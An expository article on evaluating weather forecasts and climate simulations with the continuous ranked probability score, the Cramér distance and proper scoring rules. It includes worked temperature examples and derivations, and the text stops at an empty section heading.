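# Proper scoring rules and the Cramér distance in the evaluation of simulated weather

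## Simulated weather and the comparison of distributions

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the Cramér distance measure how well a simulated range of temperatures, rainfall totals or wind speeds agrees with observations. Weather forecasters use the CRPS to grade forecasts that give probabilities for several possible outcomes against the actual weather. Climate scientists use the Cramér distance, also called the integrated quadratic distance, to compare a long simulation with a long record. Both measures compare whole distributions, whereas older methods compared averages or day-by-day errors. Scientists prefer to compare distributions mostly because of the way weather and climate models work.

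### What a model produces

A weather or climate model is a computer program that solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one short time step after another. No computer can follow the air at every point, so the program divides the globe into boxes, called grid cells, and stores one value of each variable per cell. It represents anything smaller than a cell, such as a single thundercloud, only through approximate formulas. The output is a very large table of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed in every cell at regular intervals. Users then reduce this table to quantities such as the highest temperature of each day.

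Grid cells vary widely in size. Palmer (2011), in *Towards the Probabilistic Earth-System Simulator*, gives a spacing of about 16 kilometres for the most detailed forecast model then running at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Climate models use coarser grids because they have to simulate a century or more. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, compared fifteen climate models after moving all the output to a grid with 2.5 degrees between points, or nearly 280 kilometres from north to south. On that grid, 154 cells covered most of Europe.

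Small errors in the starting state of a simulation grow quickly, so forecasting centres run the model many times, often about fifty, from slightly different starting states or with slightly altered equations. A set of simulations of the same period is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 15 of 50 members put tomorrow's maximum above 30°C, the forecast probability of that event is 30%. Climate scientists also pool runs from different institutes. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects comparable runs of the world's climate models in numbered phases. The third, CMIP3, drew on about 24 models.

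Evaluating simulated weather also requires a record of the actual weather. Weather stations measure at single points and cover the globe unevenly, whereas a model gives one value for a whole grid cell. Researchers therefore often use a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. *Spatial and temporal dependence in distribution-based evaluation of CMIP6 daily maximum temperatures* (Virdee, Kazlauskaite and colleagues, 2025) compares five CMIP6 models and two reanalyses on the same one-degree grid from 1980 to 2014. A reanalysis is itself partly the product of a model, and two reanalyses of the same years never agree perfectly.

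As an example, the table gives invented maximum temperatures in °C for ten days in early July at one grid cell, from the reanalysis and from two climate simulations.

| July | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 26 | 28 | 31 | 35 | 33 | 29 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 28 |
| Simulation A | 24 | 21 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 35 | 33 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
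| Simulation B | 29 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 28 |

The empirical distribution of the observed row gives each of the ten values the same weight, one tenth, and ignores their order. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each temperature x, the probability that the maximum is at most x. At 25°C the observed CDF is 0.3, because three of the ten maxima (22, 24 and 25) are no higher than that. At 30°C it is 0.7, and from 35°C upwards it is 1. Its graph is a staircase that rises by a tenth at each observed value. By convention, F stands for the CDF of the simulation and G for that of the observations, or of the true climate behind them.

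### Checking by date and checking by statistics

Simulation A has a warm spell like the real one, but two days late. Whether that matters depends on the kind of simulation.

A forecast starts from a measured state of the atmosphere, and each of its values is for a particular date. If A were a forecast, it would have failed badly on 3 July, when it gave 25°C and the real maximum was 31°C. The values of a free-running simulation are not tied to real dates in this way. The historical CMIP6 runs begin in 1850, and after that nothing pulls the simulated weather back towards the real weather. The model receives the right season and the right greenhouse gases, so its Julys should resemble real Julys, but its warm and cool days need not come in the same order. The two-day lag therefore has no significance for such a simulation. Virdee and colleagues point out that comparing cell by cell and day by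 day makes climate models appear worse than they are, since random fluctuations of the weather dominate at that scale. Climate models are meant to reproduce the statistics of the weather over some larger stretch of space and time.

Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, illustrate the same distinction with a weather model that is half a year out of phase, giving summer temperatures in winter and vice versa. Its distribution of daily temperatures over the whole year is exactly right, but the correlation between simulated and observed daily temperatures is close to −1. The model fails badly as a set of dated predictions, though it would be correct if the modellers had claimed only to give the yearly distribution.

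The example also shows a weakness in checking distributions alone, because a comparison of all days with all days would not detect that a climate model had its seasons reversed. The usual remedy is to choose the pool of days carefully, for example by comparing July days with July days, which reveals the fault. Even this comparison ignores the order of the days. The empirical distribution of A would be the same if its three hottest days were scattered through the month instead of forming one hot spell, although the difference matters to a farmer or a hospital.

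The same model can be tested on both its forecasts and its climate. Palmer describes an experiment that did this using equations the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised in 1996 as a miniature atmosphere, with slow, large-scale variables coupled to fast, small-scale ones. The experimenters treated the full equations as the real world and built several simplified simulators that replaced the fast variables with a formula, in some versions with random noise added. In forecast mode, each simulator produced 75 ensemble forecasts from perfectly known starting points, and the experimenters scored them against the true values at the equivalent of perhaps three days ahead. In climate mode, each simulator ran once for a long time, and the experimenters measured the distance between its distribution of values and the true one. Simulators that did well in one mode tended to do well in the other. This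 is encouraging for anyone who wants to use weather forecasts to test climate models, though a toy system with perfect starting data is easier to simulate than the real atmosphere.

### Why averages and day-by-day errors fall short

Both simulations in the table match the observed mean of 28°C, so a comparison of means, long the standard way to assess climate models, would show no error in either. But the real July and simulation A each had three days above 30°C, while B had none, so anyone who used B to plan for heat would conclude that such days do not occur.

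The root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared daily error, gives an even worse result. It is 5.5°C for A and 3.9°C for B, so the simulation without hot days clearly scores better. A has realistic warm and cool spells on the wrong dates and is penalized twice for each, once for missing the true spell and once for simulating its own. B stays close to the average and is penalized only for the spells it misses. A simulation that gave 28°C every day would narrowly beat both.

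Palmer finds the same problem in forecasting, where dates matter, as in free-running simulations, where one could argue that day-by-day errors should not be computed at all. The average of an ensemble has a lower root-mean-square error than its individual members because averaging smooths away whatever is hard to predict. The smoothed forecast therefore leans towards normal conditions and is unlikely to show a severe storm that only some of the members contain. Palmer adds that a model with random terms for small-scale processes cannot reach as low a root-mean-square error as an equivalent model without them, even where the random terms give much better probabilities. A forecasting centre that makes a low error its main goal may therefore reject improvements that its users need.

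Comparing standard deviations as well as means would show that B is wrong, since the standard deviation is about 3.9°C for the observations and 1.1°C for B. But a simulation with five days at 24.1°C and five at 31.9°C would pass both tests. It matches the observed mean and standard deviation almost exactly, yet has five days above 30°C and none above 32°C. Skewness and other summary numbers could be added, but however many are compared, some wrong distributions would still pass.

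Several researchers have argued for comparing whole distributions. Perkins, Pitman and colleagues put the idea into practice in 2007 in *Evaluation of the AR4 climate models' simulated daily maximum temperature, minimum temperature*. They took daily rainfall and daily maximum and minimum temperatures in twelve regions of Australia and graded climate models on their probability density functions, the curves that show how often each value occurs. The statistician Peter Guttorp made the general argument in 2011, in a passage that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues quote. He wrote that climatologists often reduce a simulation to something like the global annual mean temperature and compare that with the observed figure. He thought it more appropriate to compare the distribution of the model's output over time and space with the distribution of the data than to compare point estimates, with or without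 confidence intervals. Palmer's use of a distance between distributions for long climate runs follows similar reasoning.

Virdee and colleagues also argue that matching a full distribution is better evidence of sound physics than matching the mean, because a model can get the mean right through errors that cancel but is much less likely to get the full shape right by accident. They cite a study of extreme rainfall in which the models that did best on summary statistics were not always those that did best on distributions. In their own results, however, the commonly used distances depend mostly on how close the simulated mean is to the correct one and respond only weakly to errors in the tails, so a comparison of whole distributions may still give little weight to hot days.

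Estimating a density from a finite sample also requires choosing bins or a degree of smoothing. With five-degree bins starting at 20°C, A's temperatures in the table are indistinguishable from the observations, but with one-degree bins the two agree on only eight days in ten. The CDF needs no such choice. The CDFs of A and the observations differ only over two one-degree stretches, by a tenth in each. B's CDF is far too steep, at 0 where the observed CDF has reached 0.3 and already at 1 where the observed CDF is still at 0.7.

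### What a distance ought to do

Two staircases can differ in many ways, and there are very many formulas for turning the difference into one number. Ferson and colleagues, who were concerned with engineering models, set out in 2008 what such a number ought to be like. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues boil the requirements down to four:

- When the simulation and the observation are both single values, the distance should be the ordinary absolute error. A simulated 31°C against an observed 28°C should give 3.
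- The distance should respond to every feature of the distributions, beyond their means and variances. The difference between means fails here, since it is zero for B.
- It should come out in physical units, so that a comparison of temperatures gives an answer in degrees. Ferson and colleagues want engineers to be able to read the result as they would read the result of a subtraction.
- It should be mathematically well behaved and well understood.

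Ferson and colleagues also wanted the distance to have no upper limit, so that a simulation 20 degrees off always scores worse than one 5 degrees off. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues dropped this as a separate requirement because it follows from the agreement with absolute error. Ferson and colleagues stressed objectivity most, meaning that two people with the same simulation and data should get the same number, with no settings for the analyst to choose.

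Their own proposal was the area between the two CDFs, which easily meets the first three criteria on the list. The fourth is vaguer and is the subject of most of the later argument over rival distances. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues defined it precisely as propriety, which requires that a simulation with the true distribution have the best expected result when the record contains only a limited number of observations.

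The CRPS and the Cramér distance are both computed from CDFs, and for both a lower value is better. The CRPS is a scoring rule, a function that takes a predicted distribution and one outcome and returns a number. It suits forecasts, such as a fifty-member ensemble forecast of the maximum temperature on 4 July, which can be scored against the observed maximum of 35°C. The Cramér distance is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that is never negative and is zero when they are equal. It suits free-running simulations, where thirty simulated Julys can be compared with thirty observed ones but no simulated day corresponds to a particular observed day. When applied to temperatures, both are in degrees. Ranking climate simulations by their average CRPS over all the observations in a record always gives the same order as ranking them by their Cramér distance from that record.

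## The continuous ranked probability score and the Cramér distance

A few lines of algebra, starting from the CRPS of a single forecast, show why the average CRPS and the Cramér distance always rank climate simulations in the same order.

### One forecast and one observation

Suppose that a five-member ensemble forecast for 4 July gives maximum temperatures of 30, 32, 33, 34 and 36°C, and that the real maximum is 35°C. The CDF of this forecast, F, rises by a fifth at each member's value. The observation has a CDF too, which is 0 below 35°C and 1 from 35°C upwards, since nothing about the value is uncertain any more. The CRPS is the squared gap between these two curves, integrated over all temperatures:

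CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here y is the observation, and 1{x ≥ y} is the step function that equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Both curves are flat between their steps, so in this case the integral is a short sum.

| Temperatures (°C) | Forecast CDF | Step function | Squared gap | Width (°C) | Contribution (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 32 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.08 |
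| 32 to 33 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 33 to 34 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 34 to 35 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 35 to 36 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The curves coincide below 30°C and above 36°C and add nothing there, so the CRPS is 1.28°C. Half of it comes from the interval between 34°C and 35°C, where the ensemble gave an 80% chance that the maximum would go no higher.

Each row of the table also gives the score for a yes-or-no forecast. At a threshold of 33.5°C, the ensemble gives a probability of 0.6 that the maximum will be no higher. The maximum was higher, so the ideal probability was 0, and the squared error is 0.36. (Scoring the probability of a higher maximum gives the same result, because 0.4 is 0.6 below 1.) Meteorologists call this squared error the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The CRPS is the integral of the Brier score over all thresholds.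 It therefore covers both the risk of frost and the risk of a heatwave, and it weights every degree equally, regardless of practical importance.

A third form does without CDFs altogether:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast distribution, and E is the average over all such draws. In the example, the members differ from 35°C by 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 degrees, an average of 2.4°C. There are 25 ways to draw two members, including five that repeat a member, and the average gap between the two is 2.24°C. Subtracting half of that gap, 1.12°C, from 2.4°C again gives 1.28°C.

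The equality follows from a simple fact about distances on a line. A threshold x separates two numbers a and b if one of them is at most x and the other is above it, and |a − b| is the total length of the stretch of thresholds that do so. The average of |X − y| is therefore the probability that x separates X from y, integrated over x. That probability is F(x) when x is below y, and 1 − F(x) when x is y or more. The probability that x separates two independent draws X and X′ is 2F(x)(1 − F(x)), because either one may be the lower. Subtracting half of this leaves, for x below y,

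F − F(1 − F) = F²

and, for x from y upwards,

(1 − F) − F(1 − F) = (1 − F)²

These are the squared gaps in the definition.

The term E|X − y| penalizes members for being far from the observation, and on its own it would always favour a forecast that put all its probability on one value. The term ½ E|X − X′| offsets part of this penalty when the forecast has spread. Without the factor of ½, the offset would grow faster than the penalty as the spread widened, and a forecaster could get an arbitrarily good score by making the forecast vague enough.

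A forecast of a single value has no spread, so its score is its absolute error. The ensemble mean of 33°C would score 2°C as a single-value forecast, compared with 1.28°C for the whole ensemble. Single-value and probability forecasts can therefore be compared on the same scale, in the units of the variable, such as millimetres for rain.

### Where the score came from

The idea behind the CRPS came from decision analysis, not weather forecasting. In *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1976) wanted to get people to state their beliefs about an uncertain quantity carefully. Scoring rules already existed for this purpose, but mostly for discrete outcomes.

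Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, imagine an experimenter who picks a threshold and pays a subject according to the probability the subject gave for the value falling at or below it. A subject who does not know the threshold does best to give an honest probability at every threshold, and so an honest CDF. Because the payment would still depend heavily on which threshold the experimenter picked, Matheson and Winkler integrate it over all thresholds. With the squared error as the rule for each threshold, the result is the CRPS with a minus sign, because they treat it as a reward. In a footnote, they credit Brown with reaching an apparently equivalent rule by a different route.

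Matheson and Winkler also explain that the existing rules for continuous quantities depended only on the forecast's probability density at the observed value, not on how much probability lay close by. Under such a rule, a forecast concentrated at 34°C and one concentrated at 10°C can score equally badly when the observation is 35°C. Matheson and Winkler wanted a rule that was sensitive to distance. When they replaced the continuous range of thresholds with a finite, equally weighted list, they obtained the ranked probability score, which the meteorologist Edward Epstein had introduced in 1969 for forecasts of ordered categories. The modern name of the CRPS reflects this connection.

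The score became a standard tool largely through a later review, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), which placed it within a general theory of scoring rules. The review's practical argument for working with CDFs is that many weather variables have no ordinary density. Rainfall, for example, has a substantial probability of being exactly zero. Densities can also cause problems when data are recorded in rounded steps. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the observed value, and in a 2005 prediction contest it encouraged entrants to put artificially high spikes of density on the particular values that could occur. Scores computed from CDFs do not have this problem.

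Users had been evaluating the integral numerically because they lacked explicit formulas. Gneiting and Raftery also addressed this problem, using the form with E|X − y|, which can be computed directly from a sample and leads to an exact formula for some distributions.

The sign of the CRPS can mislead readers of the older literature. Gneiting and Raftery define the score as a reward, so a higher (less negative) value is better, but they note that practitioners usually flip the sign. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) report in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most of the more recent literature treats scores as penalties. They also call the CRPS the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for real-valued variables.

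### The formula for a normal distribution

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the CRPS depends on the standardized error z = (y − μ)/σ:

CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its CDF. A forecast that is centred exactly on the observation scores 0.234σ, so even a perfectly placed forecast pays for its vagueness. When the error is very large, the score is close to the absolute error minus 0.564σ.

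Consider several forecasts for 4 July, all centred on 33°C, when the observed maximum was 35°C.

| Standard deviation of the forecast (°C) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (°C) | 2.00 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

The best standard deviation for a forecast that turns out to be 2°C off is about 2.4°C, which gives a CRPS of 1.19°C. Overconfident forecasts score worse, and so do forecasts that are much too vague. The CRPS is fairly flat near its minimum, however, so a moderate error in the spread raises the score only slightly. The Cramér distance also penalizes such errors only slightly, with more serious consequences.

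The formula also helps to explain why a score changed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses the CRPS to guide the development of its forecasting system, but a change in the score alone does not show what changed in the forecasts. In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden therefore approximate the collection of forecasts and observations at each location and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is) by a normal distribution.

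### From one observation to a whole record

A free-running simulation gives one distribution F for, say, all July days, while the observational record contains many July days. The natural way to use the CRPS is to score F against each observation and average the scores.

To see what this average measures, fix a threshold x. A share G(x) of the observations lies at or below x. For these the step function equals 1, and the squared gap is (1 − F)². For the remaining share, 1 − G, the step function equals 0, and the squared gap is F². The average squared gap at x is

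G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F²

Multiplying out gives

F² − 2FG + G

and adding and subtracting G² turns this into

(F − G)² + G(1 − G)

Integrating over all x then gives

mean CRPS = ∫ (F − G)² dx + ∫ G(1 − G) dx

The integral of (F − G)² is the Cramér distance. The integral of G(1 − G) does not depend on F, so it is the same for every simulation compared with that record. A simulation's mean CRPS is therefore its Cramér distance plus a constant, so the two measures rank simulations identically. The derivation makes no assumption about the observations, which may be few, dependent on one another or unrepresentative. If G is the true distribution, and G(x) a probability instead of a share, the same derivation gives the expected CRPS.

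The constant depends only on the observations and equals ½ E|Y − Y′|, half the average gap between two draws Y and Y′ from them. The argument is the same as for the spread of a forecast. Even a simulation with the right distribution would have a mean CRPS of this size, because a distribution does not determine which of its values will occur on a given day. For a normal distribution, the constant is 0.564 times the standard deviation.

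Matheson and Winkler had already split the expected score in this way, but they interpreted it differently because they had in mind a person stating beliefs. For them, the squared gap between the stated and the true belief rewards honesty, and the other integral rewards expertise, since someone who knows more has a narrower belief to report. In climate evaluation, the observations take the place of the true belief, and their spread does not reflect anyone's skill or lack of it.

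Averaging the form E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′| over all the observations and subtracting the constant gives the Cramér distance as

E|X − Y| − ½ E|X − X′| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

The Cramér distance compares simulated and observed values drawn at random. It is the average absolute difference between a simulated value and an observed one, minus half the average absolute difference between two simulated values and half that between two observed values.

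The mean CRPS and the Cramér distance rank models in the same order. Salazar and colleagues, whom Thorarinsdottir and colleagues cite, ranked climate models by their mean CRPS and would have got the same order from the distance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues see a slight advantage in the distance because it is never negative and has an ideal value of zero. This advantage matters more when somebody wants to know *how much* better one model is than another, since a large constant in the mean CRPS can make very different models look nearly alike.

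The constant also varies from place to place. Suppose daily maxima are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1°C on a tropical island and 5°C at an inland site. A perfect simulation would have a mean CRPS of about 0.56°C on the island and 2.8°C inland. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations. The CRPS and the Cramér distance rank simulations identically when all the simulations are judged on the same record.

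With dated forecasts, F changes every day, and the algebra applies to each day separately. G is then the distribution of what could have happened that day, given everything the forecasters could have known. Nobody can observe G, but the term that depends only on G cancels when two forecasters are compared over the same days. The difference between their expected scores is therefore the difference between their average Cramér distances from each day's G.

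### Two worked examples

Take two simulated temperatures, 20 and 24°C, and two observed ones, 21 and 23°C. The means agree and the simulation is too spread out.

The simulated CDF is 0.5 between 20 and 24°C, and the observed CDF is 0.5 between 21 and 23°C. They differ by 0.5 from 20 to 21°C and from 23 to 24°C, and coincide elsewhere. Each of these one-degree stretches contributes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25, so the Cramér distance is 0.5°C.

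For the observation 21°C, the simulated CDF is 0.5 too high from 20 to 21°C and 0.5 too low from 21 to 24°C. The squared gap is therefore 0.25 over four degrees, which gives a CRPS of 1.0°C. For the observation 23°C, the CDF is 0.5 too high from 20 to 23°C and 0.5 too low from 23 to 24°C, which also gives 1.0°C, so the mean CRPS is 1.0°C. The irreducible part is the integral of G(1 − G), which is 0.25 over the two degrees from 21 to 23°C, or 0.5°C. Subtracting it from the mean CRPS leaves 0.5°C, as before.

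The average gaps give the same answer. The four gaps between a simulated and an observed value are 1, 3, 3 and 1 degrees, and average 2. Two draws from the simulation are equally likely to differ by 0 or 4 degrees, so half their average gap is 1. Two draws from the observations are equally likely to differ by 0 or 2 degrees, so half their average gap is 0.5. The distance is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5°C.

The invented July is a longer example, with simulation A (a realistic warm spell on the wrong dates), simulation B (always close to the average) and a constant 28°C. The table compares the root-mean-square error, computed day by day, with the two measures that ignore dates.

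| Simulation | Root-mean-square error (°C) | Mean CRPS (°C) | Cramér distance (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 2.22 | 0.02 |
| B | 3.9 | 2.72 | 0.52 |
| 28°C every day | 3.9 | 3.20 | 1.00 |

Each mean CRPS exceeds the Cramér distance by the irreducible part, 2.20°C. The distributional measures reverse the order given by the daily errors, with simulation A first and the constant simulation last. The mean CRPS of the constant simulation equals its mean absolute error.

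The constant also makes the difference between A and B look much smaller in this example. B's mean CRPS is about 23% higher than A's, but its Cramér distance is 26 times as large. Ten days are far too few to compare them reliably, since two ten-day samples from the same climate can easily have a Cramér distance of half a degree.

### What the distance reacts to

Normal distributions make it possible to see how much each kind of error costs. Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024), in *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, give the Cramér distance between two normal distributions in closed form. With m for the absolute difference between the means, s and t for the two standard deviations, and r = √(s² + t²), it is

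2r φ(m/r) + m (2Φ(m/r) − 1) − (s + t)/√π

The table shows the results of this formula for simulations of a variable whose true distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For comparison, it includes the area between the two CDFs, which Ferson and colleagues proposed.

| Error in the simulation | Cramér distance | Area between the CDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.1 | 0.0028 | 0.10 |
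| Mean off by 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Mean off by 1 | 0.271 | 1.00 |
| Mean off by 2 | 0.972 | 2.00 |
| Mean off by 5 | 3.87 | 5.00 |
| Standard deviation halved | 0.046 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation doubled | 0.092 | 0.80 |
| Mean off by 1 and standard deviation doubled | 0.267 | 1.17 |

The Cramér distance penalizes small errors in the mean very lightly, because a small shift changes the CDF in proportion to the shift and the distance squares that change. For a small shift m, the distance is about 0.28m²/σ, and reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 standard deviations cuts it by a factor of nearly 100. When the shift is much larger than the spread, the two CDFs differ by about 1 over most of the range between the two means. Squaring has almost no effect there, so the distance grows by about one degree for each degree of error. At 5 standard deviations, the distance is the error minus 1.13 standard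 deviations.

The Cramér distance is therefore in degrees, but it can't be interpreted as a bias. If the standard deviation is 4°C, a model that is 4°C too warm has a Cramér distance of 1.08°C, and one that is 0.4°C too warm has a distance of 0.011°C. The distance equals the size of the bias only when comparing two single values. For two broad distributions, the area between the CDFs is much closer to the size of the bias, as the last column shows.

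Errors in the spread incur a small penalty. Doubling the standard deviation gives a penalty of 0.092, the same as moving the mean by about 0.57. The penalty is small because two CDFs with the same mean cross in the middle and stay fairly close on either side. Their largest gap is 0.16, compared with 0.38 for a mean shift of 1. Squaring the gaps makes the relative difference larger, at 0.026 against 0.147.

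This can be a drawback, because a wrong spread has large effects in the tails. In the true distribution, 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. A simulation whose mean is 0.57 standard deviations too high has the same Cramér distance from the truth as one whose standard deviation is doubled, but the first has 7.6% of its values above that level and the second has 15.9%.

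Resin and colleagues split both the Cramér distance and the area between the CDFs into a part due to shift and a part due to spread, which they call dispersion. They prove that, for normal distributions, errors in spread never make up a larger share of the Cramér distance than of the area between the CDFs. For the simulation in the bottom row of the table, the Cramér distance of 0.267 splits into 0.175 for the shift and 0.092 for the excess spread.

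They also checked whether this matters for real climate models. For each of 29 CMIP5 models, they compared the simulated distribution of monthly maximum temperatures in European summers with the observed one, cell by cell, for 1979 to 2005. The simulated distributions were consistently more spread out. This excess spread made up a substantial part of the area between the CDFs for some models, but it was largely negligible in the Cramér distance, which mostly reflected whether a model ran too warm or too cool. To assess variability, it is better to look at the two parts separately, or at the standard deviations themselves.

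In the bottom row, where the mean is off by 1, a simulation with a doubled standard deviation gets a slightly smaller distance than one with the correct standard deviation, 0.267 against 0.271. A standard deviation of 1.5 would do better still, at 0.244. Widening a misplaced distribution moves some of its probability closer to where the truth lies, just as a forecaster whose central value is 2°C off scores better with a standard deviation of 2°C than with one of 1°C. Only the true distribution has a distance of zero, but errors in mean and spread can partly offset each other, so fixing one fault in a model that has several may make its distance worse. The area between the CDFs, by contrast, rises here from 1 to 1.17 when the spread doubles.

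The Cramér distance between two distributions is the same whichever of them is the simulation. However, if the observations have a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 0.092 for a simulation with a standard deviation of 2 and 0.046 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first distance is twice the second because the distance is in the units of the variable, and the first pair of distributions is the second pair at twice the scale.

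### Names

The quantity ∫ (F − G)² dx has several names, some of which are also used for other quantities. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call it the integrated quadratic distance. Resin and colleagues call it the Cramér distance, after the Swedish statistician Harald Cramér, and treat "integrated quadratic distance" as a synonym.

Some authors take the square root and call that the Cramér distance. *Energy distance and evolution problems (2025)* notes that the square root is a metric, whereas the plain integral is not. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. The plain integral violates this in the table above, where two steps of 0.5 in the mean give 0.070 each, or 0.14 together, while a single step of 1 gives 0.271. The square roots satisfy it, since the two half steps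 are about 0.26 each and together come to slightly more than the 0.52 for the single step. However, the square root is no longer in ordinary units, since a square root of degrees means nothing to a reader, and it loses the simple relation to the mean CRPS.

The energy distance adds a factor of two. Gábor Székely introduced it in the 1980s and named it by analogy with the potential energy of objects under gravity. Its squared form is

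2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

which for a single variable is exactly twice the Cramér distance. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, apply the name to the square root of this expression. *Energy distance and evolution problems* applies it to the expression without the root. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients (2017)*, a machine-learning paper, also leaves out the root and mentions that others call the result the squared energy distance. Székely's version extends to several variables at once, which is the main reason for having a separate name.

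The Cramér–von Mises criterion is a different quantity, despite the shared name. It also squares the gap between two CDFs, but it integrates over probability instead of over the variable:

∫ (F − G)² dG

The criterion weights each gap by how often the observations fall there and ignores its width in degrees, so the result has no units. In the two-value example, the criterion is 0.125, because the CDFs agree at the observation 21°C and differ by 0.5 at the observation 23°C. If the higher simulated value rises from 24 to 40°C, the criterion stays at 0.125, since the simulated CDF has not changed at either observation, while the Cramér distance rises from 0.5 to 4.5°C. Statisticians designed the criterion to test whether a sample could have come from a given distribution. Having no units is useful for that purpose but is a serious defect when judging a simulated summer.

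The confusion is understandable, because Gneiting and Raftery describe the CRPS divergence as being "of the Cramér-von Mises type", and some papers call the Cramér distance itself the Cramér–von Mises distance. To know which distance a paper means, a reader has to check whether the integral ends in dx or in dG.

The table gives the value of each quantity in two simple cases. The first compares a single simulated value of 31°C with a single observed value of 28°C. The second compares two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by 1.

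| Quantity | Names in use | 31°C against 28°C | Means 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∫ (F − G)² dx | Cramér distance, integrated quadratic distance | 3 | 0.271 |
| Its square root | Cramér distance, in some works | 1.73 | 0.520 |
| Twice the integral | Energy distance, squared energy distance | 6 | 0.542 |
| Square root of twice the integral | Energy distance | 2.45 | 0.736 |
| ∫ (F − G)² dG | Cramér–von Mises criterion | 1 | 0.080 |

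Comparing two single values is a quick way to check which definition of the Cramér distance a function uses when its documentation is vague. If the function returns 3 for 31 and 28, its definition matches the CRPS.

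## Propriety, and the distances that lack it

When several simulations are compared with a limited number of observations, one that is too narrow can have a smaller expected area between its CDF and the observed CDF than one with the true distribution. The area is therefore a flawed way to rank simulations, although it seems better than the Cramér distance for expressing error in degrees.

### Proper scoring rules

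Suppose a forecaster believes that tomorrow's maximum temperature has the distribution G. For any forecast F, the forecaster can work out the average score that F would receive if this belief were right. Write s(F, G) for that expected score, with lower values better. A scoring rule is proper if

s(G, G) ≤ s(F, G)

for all F and G, so that no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, because its expected value is the Cramér distance between F and G plus a constant, and the distance is zero only when F equals G.

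An improper rule can look sensible and still reward forecasters for hiding their uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that statisticians have used to choose between fitted models. It adds the variance of the forecast to the squared error of the forecast mean, and so seems to penalize both vagueness and inaccuracy. If a forecaster believes in a mean of 28°C and a standard deviation of 4°C, the expected penalty for reporting that belief is 16 + 16 = 32, while the expected penalty for forecasting exactly 28°C is only 16.

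The idea of propriety is about as old as the Brier score. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy was the first to state the condition clearly, in 1956. The word "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy.

### Propriety for a whole record

A free-running simulation faces a record of k observations instead of a single outcome. Write G for the true distribution behind the record and Ĝ for the empirical distribution of the k observations. Ĝ differs from G by chance, and the evaluator only ever sees Ĝ. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues carried the idea of propriety over to this setting. A divergence d is k-proper if, averaged over all the records of k observations that G could produce,

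E d(G, Ĝ) ≤ E d(F, Ĝ)

for every F and G. It is asymptotically proper if the inequality holds in the limit as k grows without bound.

Any proper scoring rule with finite s(G, G) gives a divergence, d(F, G) = s(F, G) − s(G, G), which is how far the expected score of F exceeds that of the truth. For the CRPS, this is the Cramér distance. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call such divergences score divergences and prove that all of them are k-proper for every k. The proof is short:

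1. Put Ĝ in place of G. The term s(F, Ĝ) is then the mean score of F over the k observations, and d(F, Ĝ) is this mean score minus s(Ĝ, Ĝ).
2. Average over all possible records. Each observation has the distribution G, so the expected mean score is s(F, G).
3. The term s(Ĝ, Ĝ) changes from record to record but does not involve F. Its average is therefore some number c that is the same for every simulation.
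4. The expected divergence of F is s(F, G) − c and that of the truth is s(G, G) − c. Because the scoring rule is proper, the truth's value is no larger.

The argument holds for any k. It also does not require the observations to be independent, since step 2 requires only that each have the distribution G. Not needing independence is useful for weather, where one hot day tends to follow another.

Asymptotic propriety is much easier to achieve. A distance has this property if its value between the truth and a sample from the truth stays bounded and shrinks to zero as the sample grows, which is true of nearly every distance in common use. But the number of years or grid cells usually limits the sample size k, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out that it is hard to know whether a given k is large enough. They therefore advise ranking models with a divergence that is proper at every k.

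### A uniform truth and one observation

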